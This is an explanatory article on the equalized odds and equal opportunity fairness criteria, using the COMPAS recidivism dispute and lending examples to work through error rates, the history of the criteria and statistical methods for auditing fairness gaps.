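# Equalized odds and equal opportunity: fairness as equal error rates between groups, and its limits beyond binary prediction

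## Classifiers, groups and kinds of error

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are two statistical criteria for judging whether an automated decision rule treats groups of people fairly. Equalized odds requires the rule to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires equal error rates only among people whose actual outcome is the favourable one, such as borrowers who repay their loans. The groups are usually protected groups, whose members share an attribute such as race or sex. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both criteria. In the same year, a dispute over a risk score in a Florida county drew wide public attention to the question of fairness between groups. The counts from that county are small enough to work through by hand, and they illustrate nearly every term in the subject.

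### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier is a rule that takes the information a bank, court or employer holds about a person and returns one of a fixed set of answers. In the simplest case there are two answers, positive (Ŷ = 1) and negative (Ŷ = 0). Many classifiers first compute a score R, which rises with the estimated chance of the positive outcome. Someone then picks a threshold, and everyone whose score is above it is classified as positive. The threshold is a policy choice. A lower threshold correctly identifies more of the people who will have the positive outcome, but also wrongly classifies more of the others as positive.

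Building or checking a classifier requires past cases with recorded outcomes. The recorded outcome is the label, Y, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a defendant returned to court on a new charge. Calling an outcome "positive" is a coding convention and doesn't imply approval. The positive outcome is usually repayment in lending and a new crime in criminal justice.

The company Northpointe makes COMPAS, the score in the Florida dispute. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's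 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines the label as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court hearing.

So from here on, "reoffended" means "had a new arrest", which can differ from whether the person committed a new offence. Where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, or arrest more readily, a Black and a white defendant who commit the same offence can get different labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias and see no easy fix for it, because arrests and convictions are typically the only outcomes anyone observes.

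### Four cells and the rates they yield

ProPublica put medium and high scores together as "higher risk", which places the threshold between 4 and 5. It took its cue from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, according to which supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, every defendant falls into one of four cells:

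| | Low score | Higher-risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The 805 Black defendants who got a higher-risk score and then did not reoffend are false positives. The 532 with a low score who did reoffend are false negatives. The other two cells hold the correct calls, 990 true negatives and 1,369 true positives. Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. Each of the usual rates is one cell, or one total, divided by another total:

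| Rate | What it divides | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | reoffenders, by everyone in the group | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives, by all who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | true positives, by all who reoffended | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives, by all with a higher-risk score | 63.0% | 59.1% |

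The base rate describes the group and would be the same if COMPAS had never existed. The other three rates describe the classifier at this threshold. The FPR is the share of people flagged among those who did not reoffend, and the TPR is the share flagged among those who did. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. In symbols, the TPR is P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1) and the predictive value is P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1), with the two events swapped. Some writers prefer the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the TPR, or 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

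Denominators are easy to confuse, and confusing them can reverse a conclusion. The 45 and 23 percent are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend, but ProPublica, in its public answer to Northpointe, described them as shares of the defendants with higher-risk scores. Among those with higher-risk scores, the label was wrong for 805 of 2,174 Black defendants (37%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41%), so the gap is smaller and reversed. The 61% that ProPublica gave for how often COMPAS was right is the predictive value for the full sample of 7,214 defendants, which includes people of other races. Counting correct low scores as well gives an overall accuracy of about 65%.

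All of these rates except the base rate depend on the threshold. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp computed them at two cut-offs on a somewhat smaller sample of 5,278 Black and white defendants. With medium and high scores grouped together, the FPR was 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, the FPR fell to 14% and 5%, but the TPR also fell, from 72% to 38% for Black defendants and from 50% to 20% for white defendants. The stricter cut-off narrowed the racial gap in FPR from 20 to 9 percentage points but increased the ratio from about two to nearly three.

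### The quarrel over COMPAS

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, based its accusation of bias on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have a low one. ProPublica also fitted a regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score when prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex were held constant.

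Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge who sees a higher-risk score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, but can use the score's predictive value, which was about the same for both groups, at 63% and 59%. This kind of equality is called predictive parity.

Flores and his co-authors, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS, defended it on a related ground, calibration. In its full form, calibration within groups applies to the score before any threshold is set. It requires that among people with score r, the share with the positive outcome is r in every group. For example, 60% of the Black people and 60% of the white people with a score of 0.6 would reoffend. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so its defenders tested a looser version, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both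 groups, whatever that rate is. COMPAS does fairly well on that test. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of the white and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended. In the rejoinder's figures, the rates for white and Black defendants were 73% and 75% in the high band and 53% and 56% in the medium band. The low band fits less well, at 29% and 35%.

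Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. The "higher risk" category includes everyone who scored from 5 to 10, and the distribution of scores within it can differ by group. In the rejoinder's counts, 46% of the Black defendants in this category had scores of 8 or more, compared with 32% of the white defendants. That difference would produce a somewhat higher predictive value for Black defendants even if each score band carried exactly the same risk for both groups.

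The rejoinder also objected to turning a three-band estimate of probability into a yes-or-no prediction and then counting the "errors", and to a regression that used later arrests to explain an earlier score. The first objection has some force as a description of what COMPAS was for, but less as a defence of how courts use the score. A judge at a bail hearing has to release or detain, and wherever the cut-off falls, some people who would not have reoffended will score above it. Chouldechova checked the whole range of cut-offs and found unequal error rates throughout, so the disparity does not depend on the one ProPublica chose.

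ProPublica stood by its findings and replied to Northpointe that the results look different from the perspective of defendants, particularly those whom the score wrongly marked as future criminals. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician whom ProPublica consulted, agreed that a score could be unbiased for the person passing sentence but biased for the person receiving it. Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right, but no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both. Chouldechova and others proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates. The case is still the standard illustration ten years later, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same Broward County percentages to introduce the measurement of fairness.

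### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, a third kind of equality, requires the same share of positive decisions in every group, whatever the actual outcomes. It is the oldest and simplest of these ideas, but it played little part in the dispute. COMPAS is far from meeting it, since 58.8% of Black defendants received a higher-risk score, compared with 34.8% of white defendants.

American employment practice uses a looser version of this criterion, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes the rule as requiring the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule does not govern bail, but the same comparison can be made there. If a low score is the favourable result, the selection rates are 41.2% and 65.2%, so the first is 63% of the second, below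 the 80% threshold.

Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, had two objections to demographic parity. One was that it permits carelessness. A bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in another, and it would still pass if it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will, because a bank with little data on past borrowers from one group will be worse at telling who in that group can repay.

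The other objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In Broward County, a perfect predictor would have marked 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants as future reoffenders, which violates demographic parity. However, if the arrests used as labels reflect biased policing, a perfect forecast of them reproduces the bias, which might be a reason to want demographic parity. Chouldechova finds the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to motivate for predicting crime.

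### Why leaving out the group does not help

Keeping race out of a classifier does not necessarily prevent these disparities. None of the 137 COMPAS questions is about race, and the disparities in the table arose anyway.

Hardt and colleagues call removing the group attribute from the data "fairness through unawareness" and say it fails because of redundant encodings, which are other features that reveal the group. Suppose a lender deletes the column for race but keeps those for neighbourhood, schooling and job history. Each may be only loosely related to race, but together they can predict it rather well. If race and the label are correlated in the past data, a learning procedure can recover much of that correlation from the remaining columns, because it uses whatever helps it predict the label. In Broward County, prior arrests carried some of this information about race. Black defendants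 were more likely to have them, and since prior arrests predict new ones, a formula that counts them will give Black defendants higher scores on average without using race.

One could also delete the features that reveal group membership. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that removing them lowers accuracy. The same item can both predict the outcome and act as a proxy for the group. A bank that judged applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, could turn away creditworthy people from minority groups who live in high-risk areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken this to redlining, the illegal practice of withholding loans from such areas, and add that the bank's scores might still be perfectly calibrated. This example counts against deleting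 features as a remedy, because the bank would make its decisions fairer by using more information about each applicant.

Sometimes the information a score lacks is group membership. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a score that ignores sex can overstate the risk for women. ProPublica's data show a similar pattern for reoffending in general. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin used sex-specific tools.

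A court or bank that never records the group also cannot compare its error rates between groups. Calculating the rates in the tables above requires only each person's group G, decision Ŷ and outcome Y. Because the calculation doesn't use the 137 answers or the formula that combines them, reporters could audit a score whose workings the company kept secret.

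## What the two criteria require

Hardt and colleagues define both criteria using only those three quantities, G, Ŷ and Y. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y, which means that among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's group does not help predict the classifier's decision. For example, among loan applicants who would repay, the classifier must approve each group at the same rate. The same must hold among applicants who would default. Overall approval rates can still differ, since one group may contain a larger share of people who would repay.

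### From independence to equal rates

In symbols, equalized odds requires that for every decision ŷ, group g and outcome y,

P(Ŷ = ŷ | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y).

The right-hand side doesn't mention the group, so the left-hand side must be the same number for all groups. With two groups, two decisions and two outcomes, this comes down to two equalities:

- Equal TPR: P(Ŷ=1 | G=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=1, Y=1)
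- Equal FPR: P(Ŷ=1 | G=0, Y=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=1, Y=0)

The chances of a positive and a negative decision add up to 1, so if groups have equal chances of a positive decision, they also have equal chances of a negative one. Ŷ = 0 therefore needs no separate condition.

Equal TPRs and FPRs also imply conditional independence. The TPR of the whole population is an average of the groups' TPRs, weighted by how many people with a positive outcome each group contributes. If the TPR is 80% in both groups, it is also 80% overall, so among people with a positive outcome, knowing someone's group doesn't change the probability of a positive prediction. The same reasoning applies to the FPR, so in the binary case the two conditions are equivalent. The general formula also covers outcomes with many possible values, where two equalities are no longer enough.

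### Scores and ROC curves

For a score, R replaces Ŷ and must be independent of G given Y. ROC curves provide a way to check this. For each threshold t, everyone in a group with R > t is marked positive, which gives one point on that group's curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. As t falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody is marked positive, to (1, 1), where everybody is.

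Each point on group g's ROC curve has coordinates P(R > t | Y=0, G=g) and P(R > t | Y=1, G=g). Taken over all t, these probabilities determine the distribution of scores among the group's members with each outcome. If two groups' points coincide at every t, their score distributions given Y are therefore equal, so the score is independent of group given Y. Conversely, equal distributions give equal points. A score therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly when the groups' ROC curves coincide at every threshold, and applying any single threshold to everyone then yields a classifier that also satisfies it.

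Two groups' ROC curves can look the same on a graph without coinciding at every threshold. Suppose a formula adds one point to the score of everyone in one group and otherwise treats the groups alike. Both groups trace the same curve, but a cut-off of 6 in the favoured group gives the same error rates as a cut-off of 5 in the other, so a shared cut-off produces unequal error rates. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and reserve "identical" for curves that agree at every threshold. Equal error rates at one threshold also do not guarantee equal rates at others. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, point out that developers sometimes train a model to be fair at its default threshold, such as 0.5, although a different threshold can change its fairness greatly.

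### Which outcome counts as favourable

Equal opportunity keeps only one of the two equalities, the one for people whose actual outcome is favourable. Hardt and colleagues write it as equal TPR because they code the favourable outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, as 1. Applicants who would repay then have the same chance of a loan in every group. The criterion doesn't require equal chances for those who would default, so a bank could lend to 10% of them in one group and 50% in another and still meet it.

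With COMPAS the coding is reversed. Y = 1 means a new arrest and Ŷ = 1 a higher-risk score, so the favourable outcome is Y = 0 and the favourable decision is Ŷ = 0. Equal opportunity therefore requires that defendants who are not rearrested have the same chance of a low score in every group. That chance is 1 minus the FPR, so the criterion equalizes the FPR. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) applies the criterion in the same way to recidivism, but adds that it can be unclear which outcome is more desirable when the outcomes are two different crimes, such as an arrest for burglary and an arrest for buying a gun on someone else's behalf.

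Another way to choose is to ask which mistake does more harm. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial decisions, on the principle that jailing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. For loans they suggest equal false negative rates, so that lenders do not refuse deserving applicants from one group more often than those from another. Both choices agree with equal opportunity under the codings above.

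Published definitions of equal opportunity differ, so readers need to check which outcome is coded as 1. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) defines it as equal TPR and uses loans as an example. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as equal FPR, which is consistent with their usual coding of the bad outcome as 1. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, also uses the term for equal FPRs among people who did not reoffend, and University of Toronto course notes from 2026 give it as another name for false-positive parity. Applying that last definition to lending, with repayment coded as 1, would equalize the rate at which defaulters in each group receive loans.

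The same confusion can arise with software. A program that computes equal opportunity as a difference in TPRs uses only the people labelled 1. If that label means reoffending, the program compares the shares of reoffenders who had higher-risk scores, which were 72% for Black and 52% for white reoffenders. Anyone who took a high TPR for an advantage would conclude that COMPAS favoured Black defendants.

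### The case for comparing people with the same outcome

A perfect predictor has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group, so it always satisfies both criteria. Hardt and colleagues consider this a main advantage over demographic parity, which rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. But a lender that approves everyone, or tosses a coin for each applicant, also has equal error rates in all groups, so the criteria should be used with some measure of accuracy.

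McNamara worked out how far equalized odds is from demographic parity. A group's rate of positive decisions is its base rate times the TPR, plus the remaining share times the FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

gap in positive decisions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, and the classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both. It approves 56% of the first group and 44% of the second, so the gap in approvals is 12 points, while the gap in repayment is 20. A perfect classifier would reproduce the full 20-point gap. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can also satisfy demographic parity only if its TPR equals its FPR. Its decisions then carry no information about who will repay.

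The earlier objection that demographic parity permits carelessness applies even when base rates are equal. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, half of whom would repay. The bank has good records on group A and can pick out exactly those 50. It knows nothing useful about group B and approves 50 people at random:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
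| Approved, would default | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 100% | 50% |
| FPR | 0% | 50% |

The approval rates match, so the bank satisfies demographic parity. But a creditworthy applicant is certain to get a loan in group A and has a 50% chance in group B, so the bank fails both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues argue that when a classifier predicts badly for a disadvantaged group, their approach makes the decision maker bear the loss, which gives it a reason to improve the predictions. Suppose the same bank earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $1,500 on a default. With no fairness rule, the bank lends to the 50 good applicants in group A and earns $50,000. Lending at random in group B loses money on average, so the bank lends to nobody there, and 50 creditworthy people go without loans because the bank has poor data on them.

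Under equal opportunity, the bank can approve all the good applicants in A only if it also approves all the good ones in B. Since it can't tell which applicants in B are good, it has to approve everyone in B. Its profit drops to $25,000, the most it can earn under the rule. If it could predict repayment in B perfectly, it would earn $100,000 with or without the rule. Better data on group B is therefore worth $50,000 to an unconstrained bank and $75,000 to one bound by equal opportunity.

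Equalized odds gives the bank an even stronger reason to get better data, but it can harm applicants as well as the bank. Because the bank can only lend at random in B, the TPR and FPR there are equal, and it has to match them in A by lending at random there too. That loses money, so it stops lending altogether. The creditworthy applicants in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. Only equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, can confine the losses to the bank, and even then the 50 people in B who default may face fees, penalties and damaged credit. The argument also assumes that the bank can improve its predictions. If no obtainable data would separate good from bad risks in group B, the rule causes these losses without making predictions better.

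### Origins and other names

This argument is more than forty years older than the 2016 paper. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers in education and employment began asking how to tell whether a test discriminated. Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program that became a journal article in 1973, proposed an "equal opportunity model" with the same formula as equal TPR. People who could succeed if selected should have the same probability of selection, whatever their group. Cole objected to the usual practice of admitting the applicants with the highest predicted performance because it penalized groups for whom the test predicted poorly. Cole wrote that equal opportunity "places the burden of improving prediction on the selecting institution".

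Cole worked through several hypothetical cases in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. In one, the test predicts less well for the minority, and 15.9% of the minority applicants could succeed. Choosing by predicted performance admits no minority applicants. Cole's model admits 17% of them and lowers the expected success rate among everyone admitted from 81% to 75%. This is a modest loss for the institution, but the figures depend on Cole's assumption that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, with known averages and correlations in each group.

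Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, treated Cole's model as one of four distinct accounts of fair selection, another of which came from Richard Darlington. In 1971 Darlington had also described a definition under which a test is fair if group and score are uncorrelated once performance is held constant, but Cole notes that he rejected it in favour of his own model. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that the rejected definition amounts to equalized odds for a score only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, because in general two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

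Full equalized odds appeared in 1976, when Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal TPRs and equal true negative rates. They did not recommend it, partly because they believed it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell call this belief a flaw, and the lender above, with base rates of 60% and 40%, is a counterexample. Work on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976. Researchers had several incompatible criteria and no agreed way to choose among them, and in 2001 Cole called the results of the effort "ultimately disappointing".

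The idea returned in two papers from the same month, one by Hardt and colleagues and the other by Zafar and colleagues. Zafar and colleagues use the term "disparate mistreatment" for differences in misclassification rates between groups. Their term covers five rates: the overall error rate, the FPR, the false negative rate, and the shares of wrong decisions among people marked positive and among people marked negative. Equalized odds concerns only the FPR and the false negative rate. Zafar and colleagues also developed a way to train classifiers under such constraints. They recommend comparing misclassification rates only where reliable records show which past decisions were correct. In hiring, where the records may only repeat the biased judgments of earlier managers, they consider comparing selection rates more suitable.

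Equalized odds has several other names. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* lists "separation" and Chouldechova's term "error rate balance", and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* uses "conditional procedure accuracy equality" for a closely related definition. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) defines "predictive equality" as equal FPR alone. For a risk score like COMPAS, this is the same as equal opportunity, but for loans it is the condition that equalized odds adds to equal opportunity. Separation is also easy to confuse with "sufficiency", and Hutchinson and Mitchell print one word for the other at one point. Sufficiency swaps the roles of decision and outcome, requiring Y to be independent of G given Ŷ.

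## Measuring the gaps and testing whether they are real

Both criteria require groups' error rates to be exactly equal, but in a finite set of records they almost never are, even if the classifier treats the groups alike. An auditor therefore has to estimate the gaps and then check whether chance or faulty records could have produced them.

### From counts to a single number

Auditors usually estimate the TPR and FPR as simple shares of the people in the audit data, as with the COMPAS rates. In Broward County, the FPR was 21.4 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the TPR was 19.7 points higher.

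Audits often compress these two gaps into one number. One choice is the larger gap, here 21.4 points. Another is the average odds difference, which *FairBalance* (2021) defines as the average of the TPR and FPR differences, here 20.6 points. An auditor can also divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.52 for the FPR and 0.73 for the TPR. These summaries can rank two classifiers differently:

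| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR in the two groups | 80% and 70% | 80% and 74% |
| FPR in the two groups | 20% and 20% | 8% and 2% |
| Larger gap | 10 points | 6 points |
| Average gap | 5 points | 6 points |
| Lowest ratio | 0.88 | 0.25 |

B looks fairer when judged by the larger gap, while A looks fairer by the average or the ratio. The larger gap does not reflect A's equal FPRs. The ratio magnifies differences between low rates, so it makes B look bad even though its FPRs are only 6 points apart. An average of signed gaps can hide a violation. If one group's TPR is 6 points higher and its FPR 6 points lower, the classifier is more accurate for that group, but the signed average is zero. Publishing all four rates avoids these problems.

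Averaging over tasks loses more detail. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 120 prediction tasks, mostly using fairness differences averaged over all of them. Its model improved on the strongest comparable one by 32–75%, but an average can't show whether the gap grew in some tasks.

With many groups there are many pairs to compare. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) computes a metric for every combination of attributes, such as race and sex, and divides the lowest value by the highest. This stops a good average from hiding one badly treated group, but it also tends to select groups whose values are extreme by chance in the sample.

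### How large a gap chance can produce

Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside, reasoning that when groups and outcomes are fairly balanced, ordinary samples give very accurate estimates of the eight cells in a table like the one for COMPAS. That is true for Broward County but not for many other audits.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For a rate p estimated from n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a gap between two groups, the squared standard errors add up:

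standard error of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

For the FPR, n counts only people who did not reoffend. The rate was 44.8% for 1,795 Black defendants and 23.5% for 1,488 white defendants, a gap of 21.3 points with a standard error of about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. The interval for the FPR gap is 18.2 to 24.5 points. The TPR gap has a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval of 16.0 to 23.5 points. Both gaps are more than ten standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

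ProPublica requested the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, not a random sample of them. The intervals therefore make sense only if we treat those defendants as a sample of the people COMPAS would score under similar conditions.

Suppose a lender's records include 40 qualified applicants from one group, 28 of whom got loans. The estimated TPR is 70%, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 56% to 84%. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take 2,100 qualified applicants, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Adding unqualified applicants wouldn't reduce it, since the TPR is calculated only from qualified ones. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) points out that this can make equal opportunity harder to audit than demographic parity, which uses the decisions for all applicants.

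Equalized odds also requires two comparisons, which raises the risk of a false alarm. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests each rate at the 2.5% level to keep the overall risk at 5% or less. All the models it tested failed. Its tests were one-sided, so they could detect a gap only in the direction the auditor chose in advance.

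### Shuffling the groups

A permutation test estimates the effect of chance without a formula for the standard error. The auditor randomly reassigns the group labels among the people in the data, recomputes the gap, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the gaps from shuffled labels, the auditor rejects equality at the 5% level.

The simplest permutation test is unreliable when base rates differ, as DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020). They simulated a classifier with the same 10% false negative rate in two groups of 200 people. The positive outcome occurred in 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Since the false negative rates were equal, a test at the 5% level should have rejected equality in 5% of the 10,000 simulations, but the simple permutation test rejected it in 12.2%.

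Group A had about 160 people with a positive outcome and group B about 40, so the standard error of the gap is 5.3 points. Shuffling mixes the groups, leaving about 100 such people in each, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. The shuffled gaps therefore vary too little, which makes an ordinary gap look unusual.

DiCiccio and colleagues correct this by dividing each gap by its estimated standard error before comparing it with the others. This brought the rejection rate to 4.9%, whereas a basic bootstrap, which resamples people with replacement within each group, rejected equality in 10.8% of simulations. Another remedy is to shuffle only among people with the same outcome, which keeps the 160 and the 40 unchanged. FairTest, an open-source auditing package, had already made the mistake of relying on the simple version. On simulated data in which a protected attribute was uncorrelated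 with a model's errors, DiCiccio and colleagues found that its test indicated a correlation 75% of the time.

### Testing independence directly

If the outcome is a number, such as a patient's medical costs, there is no pair of rates to compare. The auditor has to test whether the prediction and the group are independent given the outcome. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, proposed what they describe as the first formal test of equalized odds. It uses artificial group labels, which they call fair dummies:

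1. Estimate how likely each group is at each value of the outcome Y.
2. Split the audit data in two. On the first part, fit a model that predicts the output Ŷ from G and Y.
3. On the second part, measure this model's error using people's real groups.
4. Give everyone in the second part a dummy group, drawn at random with the probabilities for their outcome, and measure the error again. Repeat this many times.
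5. Count how often the dummies give an error at least as low as the real groups do. Add 1 to the count and to the number of repeats, then divide. The result is the p-value.

The draw does not use Ŷ, so the dummies satisfy equalized odds by construction. If the real groups satisfy it too, they help predict Ŷ no better than the dummies do, and a low p-value is rare. If the classifier violates equalized odds, the real groups usually give a lower error than nearly all the dummies. (The 2020 preprint reverses the comparison in step 5, which would give unfair predictors high p-values when the measure is squared error.) The guarantee against false alarms holds for any model the auditor fits in step 2, although a poor model will miss violations. The guarantee also requires the correct probabilities in step 1, which the auditor has to estimate in practice.

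Romano and colleagues tried the test on simulated data in which 90% of people belonged to one group. An ordinary linear regression made errors almost three times as large for the minority as for the majority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. For a second model, trained to approximate equalized odds, the p-value was 0.452.

### What a passed test is worth

A p-value of 0.452 means that the data are compatible with equalized odds, but doesn't show that it holds. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) nonetheless proposes a "certificate of fairness" for any model whose test does not reject zero disparity. Suppose a lender approves 28 of 40 qualified applicants in one group and 22 of 40 in another. The gap is 15 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 36 points. Because that includes zero, the lender would get a certificate. This rule makes it easier for companies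 to pass if they keep less data.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million qualified applicants in each group and TPRs near 70%, a gap of 0.2 points is statistically significant, though few people would call it unfair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor states in advance. For the FPR gap in Broward County, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 18.7 points, so an auditor could certify a violation at any tolerance below that.

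Their COMPAS example compares positive predictive value, which is 3.8 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They report a 90% lower bound of 2.5 points on this gap and certify that it exceeds a tolerance of 1 point at both the 90% and 95% levels. But they treat the value for white defendants as exact, although it is estimated from only 854 people. Including its sampling error lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at the 90% level and 0.6 at the 95% level, so the violation can be certified only at the 90% level.

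Tang and colleagues also distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse error, and screening for one, where a miss is worse. In one simulation, they audited 26 groups at once, half of which had disparities twice the tolerance. The certification method caught 19% of these groups, and the most sensitive screening method caught 58%. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, certification wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and screening did so in 90%. A screening result is therefore a reason to collect more data but is too weak to justify a penalty.

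### Small intersecting groups

A classifier can have similar error rates for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, but still have much higher error rates for Black women. Checking for this requires dividing the data into smaller subgroups. If the 40 qualified applicants above divide evenly by sex and three age bands, each subgroup has about seven people, and an estimated TPR of 70% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

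The formula breaks down for subgroups this small. If all seven people in a subgroup got loans, the estimated rate is 100% and the estimated standard error is zero, as if the rate were known exactly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian method when any of the relevant counts is below 30. The method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then updates on the data. For seven approvals out of seven, it gives a 95% interval from 63% to nearly 100%.

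No method can detect much in a very small group. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a small group's results must be before their test for demographic parity detects a disadvantage. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least six of its members receive unfavourable decisions. If 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, the group must have at least 35 members, and at that size all of them must have been refused. They call this a resolution limit. A test for equal opportunity counts only qualified members, so the whole group must be larger still.

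Comparing only the groups with the highest and lowest estimates magnifies the effect of sampling noise. Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 70% in each of 20 groups, and the audit data contain 40 qualified people from each. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 27 percentage points on average, with a ratio below 0.7, even though the true rates are equal. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity across many groups are statistically biased because they ignore sampling variance, and develops an estimator that corrects for this. The correction must also account for the extra variability that bootstrapping adds.

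*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that auditors often drop small groups or merge them into "other", so harm to those groups goes unnoticed. The paper instead uses a regression that shares information between subgroups, which gave usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 people. This method relies on an assumption about how subgroups resemble each other, and it is most likely to smooth away problems that are peculiar to one subgroup.

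*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a subgroup's gap that sampling noise cannot explain. If the gap's confidence interval contains zero, the gap counts as zero. This prevents false alarms, but the gap for a group of seven people would nearly always count as zero, however badly the classifier treated them. Collecting more data on the smallest groups is the only remedy that does not depend on choosing a rule like this one.

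### Guessed groups and wrong labels

Many lenders and hospitals don't record race, so auditors guess it from other information, such as surnames and addresses. Random mistakes in these guesses shrink the measured gap. For example, two equally large groups of people who did not reoffend might have FPRs of 45% and 23%. If the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each group, the measured rates are 40.6% and 27.4%, and the gap falls from 22 points to about 13.

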